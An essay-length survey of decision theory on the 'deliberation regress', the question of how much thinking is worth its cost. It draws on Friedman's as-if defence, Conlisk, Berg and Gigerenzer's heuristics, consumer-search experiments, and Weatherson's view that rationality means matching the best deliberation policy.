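Deciding how to decide is worthwhile here, and ordinary expected utility is enough to show it. Schwarz's result doesn't apply, because the simulation's output is evidence about the ice. Aiming straight for the most accurate answer is a worse plan than running the simulation, because it will probably fail. Adam Morton (2005), reviewing Paul Weirich's *Realistic Decision Theory*, warned that ideal standards can create this danger by requiring a first step that we are able to take but that turns out badly unless we follow it with something too hard for us.

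Icard drew up the table, though, and a scientist who had to do so would face extra work that the table doesn't count. Icard also left such work out of a computer experiment that compared simulated agents on 100,000 random decision problems. Seven agents always drew a fixed number of random samples from a model of the situation before acting. Another first applied a crude rule that prescribed fewer samples when the penalty for each sample was higher. This agent averaged 68.5, against 67.4 for the best of the others, even though applying the rule carried the same penalty as an extra sample. So a little metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason, can bring a net benefit. But Icard supplied the rule, and the result doesn't count the work of finding it.

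### Choosing a program

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) treats the agent as choosing a program instead of an act. Formally, the program is a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, and the agent's utility depends on both the program's answer and the resources needed to run it.

In the main example, someone must say whether a number is prime. A correct answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. If a reliable test takes effort worth $200, running it nets $800. When primes and non-primes are equally likely, the test is the best choice, because always answering "not prime" earns $0 on average and passing earns $1. If the number is instead drawn at random from those below 2^40, the chance that it is prime is only about one in 27. Always answering "not prime" then earns about $925 on average, which is more than the test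 nets.

Schwarz's argument has a counterpart in primality testing. If the agent chooses a program after seeing the number, the best choice is a trivial program that just prints the right answer, "prime" or "not prime", and stops. No program that tests the number can do better. But as Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) note in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, the agent doesn't know which trivial program is the right one.

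One way to avoid this is to make the agent choose before it sees the number, so that a single program must serve for many numbers, as a deliberation policy does. Halpern and colleagues prefer to let the agent assign some probability to mathematically impossible states. No possible state of the world makes 91 prime, since 91 is 7 × 13, but someone who hasn't noticed this can think it might be. For that person, the program that prints "prime" may or may not be right, so a test may be worth running. Icard reports that Hacking is often credited with first suggesting, in a 1967 paper, that limited agents be modeled this way.

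This looks like the sort of model that Schwarz wanted, but in a comment below his own article he described Halpern's approach as a version of the process-option response and doubted that it addressed the central problem. He thought the probabilities of impossible states deserved a closer look. The model also leaves out the effort of choosing a program. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), which applies the same approach to games, running a program lowers a player's utility, but working out which program is best does not. In Conlisk's terms, the agent has a correct solution to F(P) at no loss of utility. Halpern and Pass do let the difficulty of thinking of a program count against it, but the agent must still compare the programs it has thought of.

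### Options the agent hasn't thought of

Schwarz's agent can only end up on one of the two roads it started with. Igor Douven (2002), in *Decision theory and the rationality of further deliberation*, objects to the fiction that agents start with a ready-made list of options, and argues that a recognisably Bayesian theory can do without it. Thinking may bring a new option to mind. Suppose the agent at the fork sees a one-in-three chance that a moment's thought, which again reduces its utility by 1, will remind it of a footpath worth 18. Thinking is then worth 18/3 + 12 × 2/3 − 1 = 13, which is more than the 12 it would get by going Left at once. This holds even if the agent knows exactly what Left and Right are worth, so it doesn't depend on the agent being bad at arithmetic.

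Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, keeps the options the same but relaxes rationality's requirement to maximise utility for agents who can't identify the best option, or whose problem isn't important enough to justify the effort. He takes an irrational choice to be a blameworthy one, so the effort of thinking can excuse a choice that isn't the best. If discovering that Left is better would have reduced the agent's payoff by 5, an agent who goes Right has lost only 3 and has a good excuse.

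An agent who has an easy method of finding the best option no longer has the excuse. One such method is to ignore whatever will be the same under every option. In Weirich's example, John cares only about health and wisdom and is deciding whether to exercise. He will be wise whether or not he exercises, so he only needs to think about his health.

Weirich's condition concerns how much the problem matters. The agent need not have worked this out, so the condition does not restart the regress. Weirich evaluates decisions rather than the procedures behind them, so the excuse seems to cover someone who went Right without wondering whether the question deserved any thought.

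### When there is no time to consult the theory

A limited agent should therefore calculate only sometimes, depending on how much time and effort it takes and what it might reveal. Icard points out that the agent can't always use decision theory to decide whether to calculate, because consulting the theory is a form of deliberation, and in some situations the theory implies that the agent should not deliberate at all. He imagines a driver heading at top speed for a fork between two highways, who would take too long just working out that there is no time to think.

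Icard's solution is an agent with a quick, automatic check that determines whether to think or act, and that runs again after each bout of thinking. The agent can then reason about its own reasoning to any depth, but it never deliberates about the check. If the check works well, the driver takes one of the highways without hesitating, as decision theory requires, even though the driver hasn't used decision theory to choose.

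## The as-if defence and the evidence on how people choose

Icard's driver does what decision theory requires without consulting the theory. Economists often describe people and firms this way, and they usually cite a 1953 essay by Milton Friedman to justify it. Critics had pointed out that businessmen don't work out costs and revenues the way they do in textbooks. Friedman agreed but thought it didn't matter, because we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions.

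### Leaves, billiards and firms

Friedman's first example was a falling body, which in a vacuum falls ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32. A ball dropped from a roof takes very nearly the time the formula gives, even though air presses on it at about 15 pounds per square inch. A feather takes much longer. Friedman argued that it is pointless to ask whether 15 is close enough to zero until we have seen which objects the formula works for. The formula does worse for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, where the air is thinner, so low pressure doesn't guarantee accuracy either. He preferred to say that a ball near the ground falls as if it were in a vacuum, and he counted the circumstances in which this holds as part of the theory.

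He then made up a theory that leaves grow as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as its neighbours allowed, knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any free spot. The theory implies that leaves will be denser on the south side of a tree, but less so if something shades that side. Leaves don't reason this way, but they grow better in sunlight, so more of them survive where there is more of it, and the result is the same.

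The best-known example is the expert billiard player, whom Friedman and Savage introduced in 1948, nineteen years before Savage published his problem about the digit of pi. The expert plays as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, could judge every angle by eye and could do the sums instantly. He may say, if asked, that he just figures it out, and then rub a rabbit's foot to make sure. We can still use the formulas to predict his shots, because he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't reach much the same result.

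Friedman thought that firms similarly behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their goods, and expanded each activity until one more unit would add as much to costs as to revenue. This is an as-if model, which predicts behaviour by supposing a calculation that the agent need not perform. A businessman may really be acting from habit or at random, but a firm whose habits happen to be profitable will grow, and the others will lose money until they close or somebody rescues them. Friedman's other evidence was that economists had applied the model to many problems without refuting it, although he admitted that this record was hard to document.

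### What the defence defends

Readers have interpreted the essay in several ways, and the philosopher Uskali Mäki, who has written about it since the 1980s, doubts that the text alone settles what Friedman meant. Which claim we use the argument to support matters a good deal for the deliberation regress.

Friedman held that models of optimising agents predict behaviour well. The regress does not threaten that claim, because we can predict where leaves will grow without supposing that they have decided anything. But for the same reason, a successful prediction does not show that anybody has chosen well, or chosen at all.

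The regress applies in full to the claim that people really perform the calculations, since someone who calculates the best choice must apparently also calculate how much to calculate. Friedman gave up this claim at the outset.

People also use the as-if argument to conclude that agents are rational, but the argument is not enough on its own. The billiard player and the leaf both behave as an optimiser would, but only the player is a candidate for rationality. To conclude from good shots that the player is rational, we need a further premise, such as 3*, which requires only that an agent's way of deciding be the best available. We also need something to exclude the leaf, and more correct predictions would not meet either need.

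Another gap in the defence is that Friedman's examples are about acts, not the thinking behind them. A player who always finds the best shot might take ten minutes over each one. He would have solved P, which ignores the time spent thinking, but he wouldn't match the optimum that takes that time into account.

### Experts and beginners

Conlisk points out that even the claim about prediction holds only if people act as if they were perfectly rational. If they don't, the same argument implies that economists should use another model. He finds evidence on both sides. He also changes the billiard example, replacing the expert with a beginner who takes a first shot in poor light, on a warped table that moves about, while friends and relatives guide the cue. He suspects that a young person planning a career and a retirement is more like this beginner than like the expert. Nobody can practise a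 whole life, so people have little chance to learn the best plan by trying it.

Selection doesn't reliably produce agents that behave as if they were optimising. Conlisk cites Sidney Winter's 1971 demonstration that competition can leave only firms that behave like optimisers, but this requires strong conditions, and later work found that the process succeeds in some circumstances and fails in others. Selection is weaker still for individuals, because someone who shops wastefully usually survives with less to spend. And when thinking takes time and effort, competition may favour a simple rule of thumb over full optimisation. That would help the agent who habitually reads only short contracts, but the survivors wouldn't behave as predicted by a model that assumes thinking takes no time or effort.

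Knight's remark that individual lapses offset each other suggests a weaker defence, that the as-if model may be wrong about nearly everyone in a market but right about the market as a whole. Conlisk describes an extreme case, a 1993 experiment in which Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder set up an auction among computer traders that bid at random, subject only to a budget. The market came close to perfect efficiency, though its traders neither computed the optimum nor behaved optimally.

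But the errors have to be unrelated, or at least fall evenly on both sides. Conlisk takes his counterargument from George Akerlof and Janet Yellen, who argued in 1985 that people often make the same mistake at the same time because they are responding to the same change in the economy. They also noticed that a mistake near the best choice does little harm to the person who makes it.

An invented example shows how these two points work together. Suppose that each of a hundred firms earns its maximum profit, 1,000, by making 100 units, and that a firm that misses this output by d units loses 0.1 × d². A firm that makes 95 units loses 2.5, or 0.25 per cent of its profit. If fifty firms make 95 and fifty make 105, total output is 10,000, the same as if every firm had optimised. But if a tax change leads fifty firms to make 95 while the rest stay at 100, total output falls to 9,750, a drop of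 2.5 per cent. If those fifty firms missed by only one unit, each would lose 0.01 per cent of its profit and total output would fall by 0.5 per cent, so the effect on output becomes larger relative to the firm's loss as the mistakes get smaller. No firm has much reason to correct such a small error, but an economist who assumed that every firm optimised would get the total wrong.

### Which problem is the agent solving?

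An economist who says that an agent behaves as if it were optimising also has to say what it is optimising. In the example of the two offers, an agent that behaves as if it were solving P reads every contract and accepts B half the time. An agent that behaves as if it were solving F(P), which counts the cost of reading, reads only the short contracts and accepts B a quarter of the time. If working out whether to read costs 0.6, an agent without the habit that behaves as if it were solving F(F(P)) reads every contract and again accepts B half the time. The claim that the agent optimises could therefore imply either rate, depending on how many levels of cost the economist counts.

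Mongin concludes from this kind of difficulty that the as-if defence moves the regress from the agent to the theorist. He imagines an economist who says that real people can't define the costs of thinking beyond some level, say the second, and so needn't consider them. Mongin replies that if these people aren't optimising at the third level, they may not be optimising in any real sense, because a plan that is best when we count two levels of cost may not be best when we count three. If they are optimising there without knowing it, the economist must assume that the third-level costs are well defined after all, then the fourth-level ones, and is back in the regress.

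This is different from the problem of how much effort the economist should make, which Friedman did notice. He wrote that the extra accuracy of a better theory has to be weighed against any extra cost of using it. An economist could then ask how long to spend on that weighing, but Hacking's advice to ignore the effort of the last step once it is small seems good enough for someone choosing a formula. Mongin's difficulty would remain even if theorising took no effort, because it concerns what people do according to the theory.

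The simplest reply is that an economist who wants predictions can pick whichever level gives the best ones. Mongin grants that the issue may not matter to somebody who cares only whether the model predicts or describes behaviour accurately. But he thinks it matters to anyone who defends optimisation as a rational way to choose, because such a principle ought to be reflectively coherent, meaning that it should give the same conclusions whether we apply it only to the circumstances or also to the way we applied it to them. A government that imposed tolerance by killing the intolerant would be following a principle that fails in a similar way.

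A better reply is to count only the effort the agent actually makes. The agent who reads only short contracts out of habit spends effort only on reading, so it is not arbitrary for the economist to stop counting there. If an agent also calculates once per contract, the economist should count that calculation too. Mongin would not call an agent who stops at some level an optimiser, but an economist interested in behaviour loses little by giving up the word.

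The bigger drawback of this reply is that the economist has to find out how the agent decides. Friedman's argument was attractive mainly because it seemed to make that unnecessary.

### Painting the bullseye

If economists don't look at how people decide, and choose the number of levels to fit the data, they can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Conlisk complained that economists already chose what people were supposed to be maximising in this way: "Where the empirical arrow falls, there we paint the utility bullseye." He cites Michael Grossman's model of health and income, which Grossman himself noted had variants that could account for any observed correlation between two variables.

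Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, make a similar criticism of behavioural economics, which set out to replace the perfectly rational agent with a psychologically realistic one. They argue that in practice it often kept the optimising agent and gave it a harder problem. Their main example is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to explain why people's choices between gambles depart from expected utility. Taken literally, the theory has the chooser adjust the probability of every outcome by one formula and its value by another, multiply the two, add up the results for each gamble, and take the gamble with the highest total. This is more work than maximising expected utility, so the theory makes the deliberation regress worse if it is read as a description of what people do.

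The theory's defenders can say, as Friedman would, that it is only meant to predict. Berg and Gigerenzer answer that its predictions aren't very good once we stop adjusting it to fit the data. A later version of the theory has five adjustable numbers. With the best settings for a collection of 100 pairs of gambles, it picks the gamble that most people chose in 99 per cent of the pairs. With the settings that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated earlier from other data, it does so in 75 per cent. The priority heuristic, which considers one feature of the gambles at a time and has no adjustable numbers, does so in 85 per cent.

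Gigerenzer helped to invent the priority heuristic, so he is not a neutral judge of the comparison. The comparison is also weaker evidence about process than the rest of the article suggests. It shows that a simple rule predicted choices better than a complicated one, which is the test Friedman recommended, but people might be choosing in a way that resembles neither rule. It does undermine the claim that a model of weighing and adding should be the default because it predicts so well.

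Berg and Gigerenzer also calculate that fully ranking N houses with K features each takes K × N × (N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 1,900 for twenty houses and ten features. A buyer who only wants the best house can keep the best one so far and compare it with each new house in turn, which takes 19 × 10 = 190 comparisons. If the buyer first throws out every house under 2,000 square feet, there may be five left, and the same method then takes only 40. The rule will sometimes discard a small house that the buyer would have loved. Whether it is a good deliberation policy depends on how often that happens and how much the buyer minds making the other 150 comparisons.

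Berg and Gigerenzer could find almost no evidence that departing from expected utility leaves people worse off, although behavioural economists tend to treat any such departure as a mistake. In experiments that Berg ran with two colleagues, people who violated expected utility earned more money than others, as did people whose preferences over time were inconsistent. So someone whose choices don't fit an as-if model of expected utility isn't necessarily choosing badly.

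### Running to catch a ball

To find out whether people compute the optimum, we need evidence about how they reach a choice. Berg and Gigerenzer's clearest case comes from baseball. In an as-if model, a fielder works out where the ball will land from its speed, angle and spin and from the wind, and then runs there. Fielders who did this would run straight to the landing place and wait, but real fielders often back away from the ball first and then come in again. Expert fielders also find it very difficult to point to where the ball will land when experimenters ask them to.

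Berg and Gigerenzer say that fielders use the gaze heuristic. The fielder waits until the ball is high, fixes his eyes on it, and runs so that his angle of gaze stays about the same. This works because his distance from the spot directly under the ball is the ball's height above his eyes divided by the tangent of that angle. At 45 degrees, for example, the tangent is 1, so he is 20 metres from the spot when the ball is 20 metres up, and 5 metres away when it is 5 metres up. The distance reaches zero when the height does, so he and the ball arrive together. A steeper angle would also work if he could run fast enough to keep it, so he doesn't need to find the best one.

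This is good evidence that the fielder doesn't compute where the ball will land, since he could presumably point to the place if he did. The evidence that his behaviour matches the optimum is less complete. He catches the ball, as he would if he had done the physics, but he doesn't take the shortest path, and Berg and Gigerenzer don't compare the heuristic with every other way of running. The heuristic may well be the best policy for someone who can't solve the equations in four seconds.

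Friedman could reply that the as-if model was only meant to predict whether fielders catch the ball, and it does that quite well. It mispredicts the route they run, much as the vacuum formula mispredicts the fall of a feather. But a coach who relied on the model might put up a screen showing wind speed and spin, while one who knew about the gaze heuristic would work on the players' running.

### Choosing among sums

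Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, studied how long people think before they choose, which the baseball example doesn't show. They gave subjects lists of ten, twenty or forty options, with all the information on view. Each option was a string of three or seven additions and subtractions, and a subject who chose it won the amount it came to. As with Savage's digit of pi, an agent who could calculate without effort would always get the right answer, but the subjects regularly missed the best option.

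The experimenters wanted to know whether the subjects were satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for taking the first option that is good enough. (Weatherson uses the word more broadly, for any way of searching that responds to the cost of searching.) Final choices alone can't settle this, because if we don't know the order in which somebody looked, we can explain any choice by saying that the option was good enough and the person hadn't yet seen the better ones. Caplin and colleagues therefore also tracked how each subject's choice changed over time. Most subjects went through the options one after another, switched when they found a better one, and stopped once they had reached a certain amount, called the reservation level. The estimated levels were as follows.

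| Operations in each option | List of 10 | List of 20 | List of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 9.54 | 11.18 | 15.54 |
| Seven | 6.36 | 9.95 | 10.84 |

By comparison, an optimiser would work out another sum as long as the expected improvement on the best amount so far outweighs the effort. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose the next sum is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 20. If the best so far is R, the expected improvement is (20 − R)²/40. If the effort of working out a sum is as bad as losing 0.4, the two are equal at R = 16, so the optimiser stops once it has found 16 or more. If the effort is as bad as losing 1.6, it stops at 12 or more.

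So harder sums should lower the reservation level, and the table shows that they did, for every length of list. But the formula doesn't include the number of options left. If the next sum isn't worth working out, it makes no difference whether five more follow it or thirty-five. An optimiser would use the same level for a short list and a long one, but the subjects' level for the easier sums rose from 9.54 to 15.54 as the lists got longer. Perhaps they reasoned that the best of forty is likely to be better than the best of ten, which is true but doesn't make the next sum likely to be any higher.

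The subjects' behaviour partly matched the optimum. They adjusted their effort in the right direction when the work got harder, but they also adjusted it when the list got longer, which they shouldn't have done. The second adjustment counts against the idea that they had computed the best stopping point, since that calculation would have given them the same level for all three lists. The result also doesn't show that they had any particular level in mind. The levels are estimated from behaviour, so satisficing may itself be an as-if model of what they were doing.

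### Watching shoppers' eyes

Weatherson describes an imaginary shopper, David, who takes the nearest can of chickpeas, checks the date on the milk and opens the egg carton to look for cracks. Cans are rarely bad, milk is bad a little more often and eggs are the riskiest, so David takes more care where it is more likely to help. Most people probably shop somewhat like this without having worked out that they should.

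Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tested people on a simpler version of the task. Subjects chose from sets of different sizes under a time limit while an eye-tracker recorded what they looked at. The eye-tracking data make it possible to assess separately whether people choose well among the options they have seen and whether they look at the right number of options, which can't be done from the final choice alone.

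Reutskaja and colleagues found their subjects "quite adept at optimizing within the set of items that they see". The subjects' stopping rule combined some features of optimal search with some of satisficing. At first they looked at good and bad items in no particular order, which was not a mistake, since nobody can tell how good an item is before looking at it. They also looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices towards the items there.

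The subjects' choices among items they had already seen were close to optimal for that smaller problem, and their rule for when to stop looking partly matched the optimal one. None of this is evidence that they computed the optimum, because an eye-tracker records where people look, not whether they have worked out how long to keep looking. The subjects also had little time to work it out.

The bias towards starting in the middle of a display is harder to classify. If good and bad items are scattered at random, somebody who always starts in the middle may end up with a different item from somebody who starts at the edge, but does no worse on average. However, a shopkeeper who knew about the habit could put the worst bargains in the middle, and the same customer, looking in the same order and stopping at the same point, would start to lose money.

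## Rationality as matching the optimal deliberation policy

The people in these experiments came fairly close to the best way of searching, with no sign that they had worked out what it was. Whether this makes them rational depends on how we understand the demand to think the right amount. It might be an instruction that a rational agent carries out, or a test that an agent's conduct passes or fails regardless of what the agent had in mind. Moral philosophers had to draw the same distinction when critics complained that utilitarianism was impossible to use.

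### A standard and a procedure

Act utilitarianism holds that the right act is whichever one does the most good. Critics object that nobody can work out in practice which act that is, and that trying to leads to paradoxes. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such objections confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. These are usually called a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure, as in Eggleston (2014), *Act utilitarianism*. The rules of a marathon are like a criterion of rightness, because they determine who has won but don't help a runner decide how to run.

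Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, applied the distinction to the deliberation regress, which he called "a famous old conundrum". He answered that it is often best not to ask how long to deliberate. A person can instead develop standing dispositions to spend more time on some decisions than on others, depending on how important they seem, how much information there is and how predictable the outcome is. He also noticed that deliberating can do harm beyond the time it takes. A timid employee who deliberates about asking for a raise will lose his nerve, and a tightrope walker is better off not reflecting on the value of concentration.

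But he did not conclude that every act the best dispositions produce is right. Someone disposed to help at once in an emergency will sometimes make a mistake that a little thought would have prevented. The disposition is still worth having, since nobody can train themselves to be quick in exactly the cases that call for it, but the mistaken act is wrong because a better one was available.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to use his criterion to defend the agent who reads only short contracts. Suppose the agent leaves a long contract unread and takes the sure 10, but the contract is worth 16. If we apply the criterion to self-interest instead of morality, the agent acted wrongly, since it could have accepted the contract unread. Railton notes that he could have used expected instead of actual results, but that wouldn't help here. The contract's terms determine its value, so an ideal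 calculator's expected utility for it is also 16.

### Weatherson's solution

Weatherson instead applies the test to the agent's way of choosing. An agent is rational if it follows the procedure that solves F(P), the problem of how to choose once we count the time and effort that choosing takes. It doesn't have to work out that the procedure is the solution, or follow it for that reason. "The thinker just has to do the right thing," he writes. An agent can follow the procedure without solving F(P), so it doesn't face the further problem of how to solve F(P).

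He needs an answer to the regress because his book is about knowledge, and he holds that a belief may fail to be knowledge if someone reached it by an irrational procedure. If the regress made every quick procedure irrational, a shopper who took a can of chickpeas off the shelf without inspecting it might not know that it was safe to eat.

Weatherson admits that the solution is easier to state than to motivate. Motivating it requires explaining why it is acceptable to follow a rule without reflecting on it, and why F(P) is the problem whose solution counts.

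In discussing unreflective rules, he borrows an idea from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who recommended looking at a limited agent from outside, as its designer would. (By Russell's own standard, bounded optimality, a machine should have the program that does best once the resources used in computing are counted against it.) A designer would give a machine rules, but not necessarily the wish to follow them or even the ability to think about them. Making the machine sensitive to the limits of its rules would be more useful, because it would then do something more complicated when that is worthwhile. The agent that skips long contracts would benefit from such a disposition, since its habit would no longer be the best one if long contracts became easier to read.

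He also appeals to Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. If following a rule always meant following another rule about how to follow it, nobody could follow any, so every finite creature must simply follow some. Few philosophers dispute this, but it proves less than Weatherson needs, since a gambler who always bets on red is simply following a rule too. The designer's point of view does more for him, because a designer would choose rules by how well they work. (He adds that the rules must track the right answer non-accidentally, which excludes at least some lucky habits.)

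### The Martian economists

Weatherson's short answer to why F(P) matters is that anyone who prefers expected utility to actual utility as a standard already has a reason to prefer F(P) to P.

Let O be the problem of choosing the dinner that would in fact turn out best. Nobody thinks a diner is irrational for failing to solve O, because the diner may have no way of knowing that the fish is off. Decision theorists therefore replace O with the problem of doing as well as possible on limited information, and their usual answer is to maximise expected utility. Let I stand for this allowance for limited information, as F stands for the allowance for the time and effort of thinking. The familiar problem P is then I(O), so it already includes one allowance for human limitations, and the dispute is about whether to add F as well.

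Conlisk imagined a planet whose economists had made the concessions in the opposite order, and Weatherson works out the details. His Martian economists assume that everybody knows every observable fact, including facts about observations that nobody has made yet, but can't always work out what follows. A driver in a Martian model knows each address she must visit and the cost of travelling between any two of them. She doesn't know the cheapest route, because ten addresses can be visited in more than 3.6 million orders.

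| Problem | What limits the agent | Who starts there |
|---|---|---|
| O | Nothing | Nobody |
| P, or I(O) | Information | Human economists |
| Q, or F(O) | Thinking | Martian economists |
| F(P), or I(Q) | Both | Nobody |

The Martians treat people as this well informed because they think it is a good assumption for a model. They don't believe it is true of anyone, just as human economists don't believe that drivers can solve every routing problem in their heads. If a colleague proposes to allow for ignorance, they answer that the proposal is ad hoc, that mistakes due to ignorance cancel out, and that competition will eliminate the ignorant anyway.

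Weatherson gives them one more argument, a regress of information. Suppose we allow for the diner's ignorance and move from Q to I(Q). The diner may also not know how much it knows, and so may not know which problem I(Q) is. We then have to allow for that ignorance too, in I(I(Q)), and so on.

Human decision theorists must regard this as a bad argument. They would presumably reply that people should maximise expected utility given the expectations and preferences they actually have, even if they aren't sure what those are. But if an agent can be subject to I(Q) without being able to identify it, the same is true of F(P). Anyone who uses the deliberation regress to dismiss F(P) must explain why the Martian regress isn't also a reason to dismiss expected utility.

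Finally, Weatherson combines the two concessions. He finds it plausible that adding the two limits has the same effect in either order, so that F(I(O)) is the same problem as I(F(O)). If so, human economists who add limited thinking and Martians who add limited information will arrive at the same problem, which he thinks is the one a rational agent solves.

### Paying for the answer

The solution to O is by definition at least as good as the solution to any of the other problems. One of Weatherson's examples, with figures added, shows why a rational agent should still want something else. Someone will earn 10 for correctly saying whether a complicated sentence is a tautology (true by its logical form alone) and nothing for a wrong answer. A computer will settle the question for a fee of 1.

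The solution to O is to announce the correct answer, whatever it is, and collect 10. Paying the fee leaves only 9, so it can't be the solution. But someone who tries for 10 has to guess, and if the two answers seem equally likely, guessing earns 5 on average.

Weatherson calls this a Jackson case, after the philosopher Frank Jackson. In such a case, the agent knows that the option with the highest expected value would not turn out best. Anyone who does better in the long run by guessing has been lucky, not rational, and guessing is also reckless if a wrong guess would harm someone else. Reading contracts has the same structure. It is never the best act, since accepting the right offer unread always pays more, but an agent that refused to read for this reason would have to guess which offer was right.

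The person who pays the fee isn't trying to get as close as possible to announcing the answer unaided. Weatherson argues that solving F(P) likewise does not mean solving P and then looking for an easier method that gives nearly the same result. So even if working out how long to think is as hard as Kimball claims in *Cognitive Economics*, an agent with good habits never has to do it.

### Chickpeas and Saturday afternoons

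David, the shopper in Weatherson's example, doesn't compare the cans of chickpeas on the shelf. He can clearly take any undamaged can within reach, because looking for the best one would take more effort than it is worth. Yet the cans' expected utilities are almost never exactly equal. One can has a tiny dent, and another has a slightly faded label, which suggests that it is older. If David had to take the can with the highest expected utility, only one would be permissible, and he would have no idea which.

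Weatherson (2023) recalls in *Knowledge* that he used to think people making practical decisions were trying to find the option with the highest expected utility. He no longer thinks that is what they are looking for, but he still compares ways of choosing by how well they work out in the long run.

David should treat eggs and chickpeas differently because they differ in the chance of a fault and the effort of finding it, as some invented figures show. Suppose that a bad purchase wastes $5 in either case. If one carton in fifty has a cracked egg, buying a carton unchecked has an expected loss of 10 cents. Lifting the lid takes 2 cents' worth of effort, so David should lift it. He should still do so if only one carton in two hundred is bad, since the expected loss is then 2.5 cents. If one can of chickpeas in a hundred thousand is bad, the expected loss is a two-hundredth of a cent, and he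 can't see inside the can anyway.

Kimball lists several ways for economists to get round the regress, and Weatherson discusses two. One is to suppose that David spent a single afternoon planning how to shop. Kimball considers this the least shocking option for economists, who could ignore the time and effort involved because such planning is so rare. Weatherson replies that there are better things to do with a Saturday afternoon. He thinks David is rational if he shops as he would have done after planning it all out, whether or not he ever did the planning.

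In the other, people optimise within a simplified picture of the world, which Kimball calls a folk theory. In his example, a household choosing investments has heard that high returns are good, risk is bad and diversification is good, but it doesn't see that the point of diversifying is to reduce risk. So it may buy several funds of the same type and believe that it has diversified.

Weatherson uses the idea differently. The household's folk theory describes its confusion, whereas David knows that his toy model of the supermarket is false. In the model, every undamaged can is safe. He uses it because a more accurate model would be more trouble than it is worth, and he would drop it if he saw a can leaking. A toy model in which no eggs are cracked would be simpler still, but he would do worse with it, even counting the effort saved by not lifting lids. So having a folk theory is not enough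 to make somebody rational, since the household follows one without any regress but chooses badly.

The drawbacks that F adds may also continue after the thinking stops. Weatherson cites a 2002 study by Barry Schwartz and colleagues, in which consumers who tried to get the best of everything were less happy with their choices than those who settled for something good enough. He is cautious about the finding, because another way of sorting people into the two groups produced no difference. But if careful choosing does lead to regret, a shopper who chooses carefully may end up worse off than one who takes home the same can with less thought.

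### Why not one level higher?

The argument from recklessness may prove too much. If calculating whether to read a contract lowers the payoff by 0.6, an agent without the habit does better by reading everything than by calculating. The agent may well know that reading everything isn't the solution to F(P), since it may realise that some contracts aren't worth reading, but it will do worse if it tries to find the solution. This is a Jackson case one level up, so the reasoning that took us from O to P and then to F(P) now seems to take us to F(F(P)).

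Weatherson can reply that nobody has to try to solve F(P), because matching its solution is enough. But then it is unclear why we should move from O to F(P). We could equally say that a rational agent matches the solution to O, and accepts each contract exactly when it is worth 16. If matching is enough at any level, he seems to assume what he set out to show in choosing F(P).

The best answer is probably that an agent can have a disposition that matches the solution to F(P). To read the short contracts and skip the long ones, it only has to look at their length. There is no such disposition for O, because nothing the agent can see before reading indicates what the contract is worth. An agent that had always accepted the right offer unread would have been guessing, and would eventually guess wrong. Moving up to F(F(P)) wouldn't help an agent that has the disposition, since F(F(P)) adds the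 resources used by a calculation that this agent doesn't make.

This answer shifts the standard slightly, to the best disposition the agent could have. It also leaves the awkward case of an agent that never acquired the habit and reads everything because calculating is too demanding. This agent does the best it can in its position but does not match the solution to F(P). Weatherson could call it irrational but blameless. Or he could count only the dispositions an agent can acquire without too much effort, but then he would have to say how much effort is too much.

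Other critics would object to leaving P at all. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, grants that a chess player who has a winning strategy has a decisive reason to play it, however hard it is to find. What the player knows already implies which strategy it is. One could hold that ignorance changes what it is rational to do, whereas slowness in working things out only explains why people fall short. The Martian example shows that this view treats ignorance more leniently than slowness, which may not be a mistake. But P can't be used to decide how much to think, since thinking in P uses no time or other resources and nobody can do too much of it.

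### Does the order of the limits matter?

Icard has a formula that makes it easier to check whether I and F give the same result in either order. A program, in his broad sense, is any process that turns what an agent perceives into what it does. The value V of a program π is

V(π) = U(π) − C(π)

where U(π) is how well the agent does by running the program and C(π) is the cost of running it. Limited information rules out programs that respond to facts the agent can't perceive. Limited thinking subtracts C from the value of each program. If we cross out the unavailable programs and then subtract the costs, we get the same list as if we subtract first and cross out afterwards, so the best program is the same.

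The order can matter if the agent is mistaken about its own costs. Suppose a colleague has told the agent that reading a long contract costs only 1, when it really costs 4. If we first allow for the agent's ignorance of the world and then subtract the real cost, the agent should skip long contracts, because reading one nets 9. If we first include the costs and then allow for the agent's ignorance of everything, including the costs, it should read them, because as far as it knows reading one nets 12.

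Weatherson can avoid this because he takes I to cover ignorance about the world but not about the agent's own place in it. How much effort thinking takes an agent is plausibly part of its place in the world. If so, the agent should skip long contracts in either order. This saves the principle, but it means the agent fell short of rationality by believing a colleague.

Practical reliabilism, which Greene (2013) defends in *Rationality and Success*, implies the opposite verdict. Just as reliabilists about knowledge assess ways of forming beliefs by how reliably they lead to the truth, Greene assesses ways of deciding by how reliably they produce whatever we take to be valuable, given what the agent believes. He includes the agent's beliefs because even the best way of betting will lose money in a rigged game. To compare two ways of deciding, we imagine the same agent using each in the circumstances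 it believes it is in, and we ignore runs of good or bad luck. The misinformed agent believes it is in a world where reading every contract averages 12, so by this test it should read them all.

Greene contrasts his approach with one that starts from seemingly self-evident principles of good reasoning and accepts whatever success or failure they bring. One of his examples comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. If they choose at random, they win half the time. But most people say heads, and if eight in ten do, someone who says heads will match a stranger eight times in ten. This strategy is difficult to derive from the axioms of rational choice, but Greene thinks it is rational because it works.

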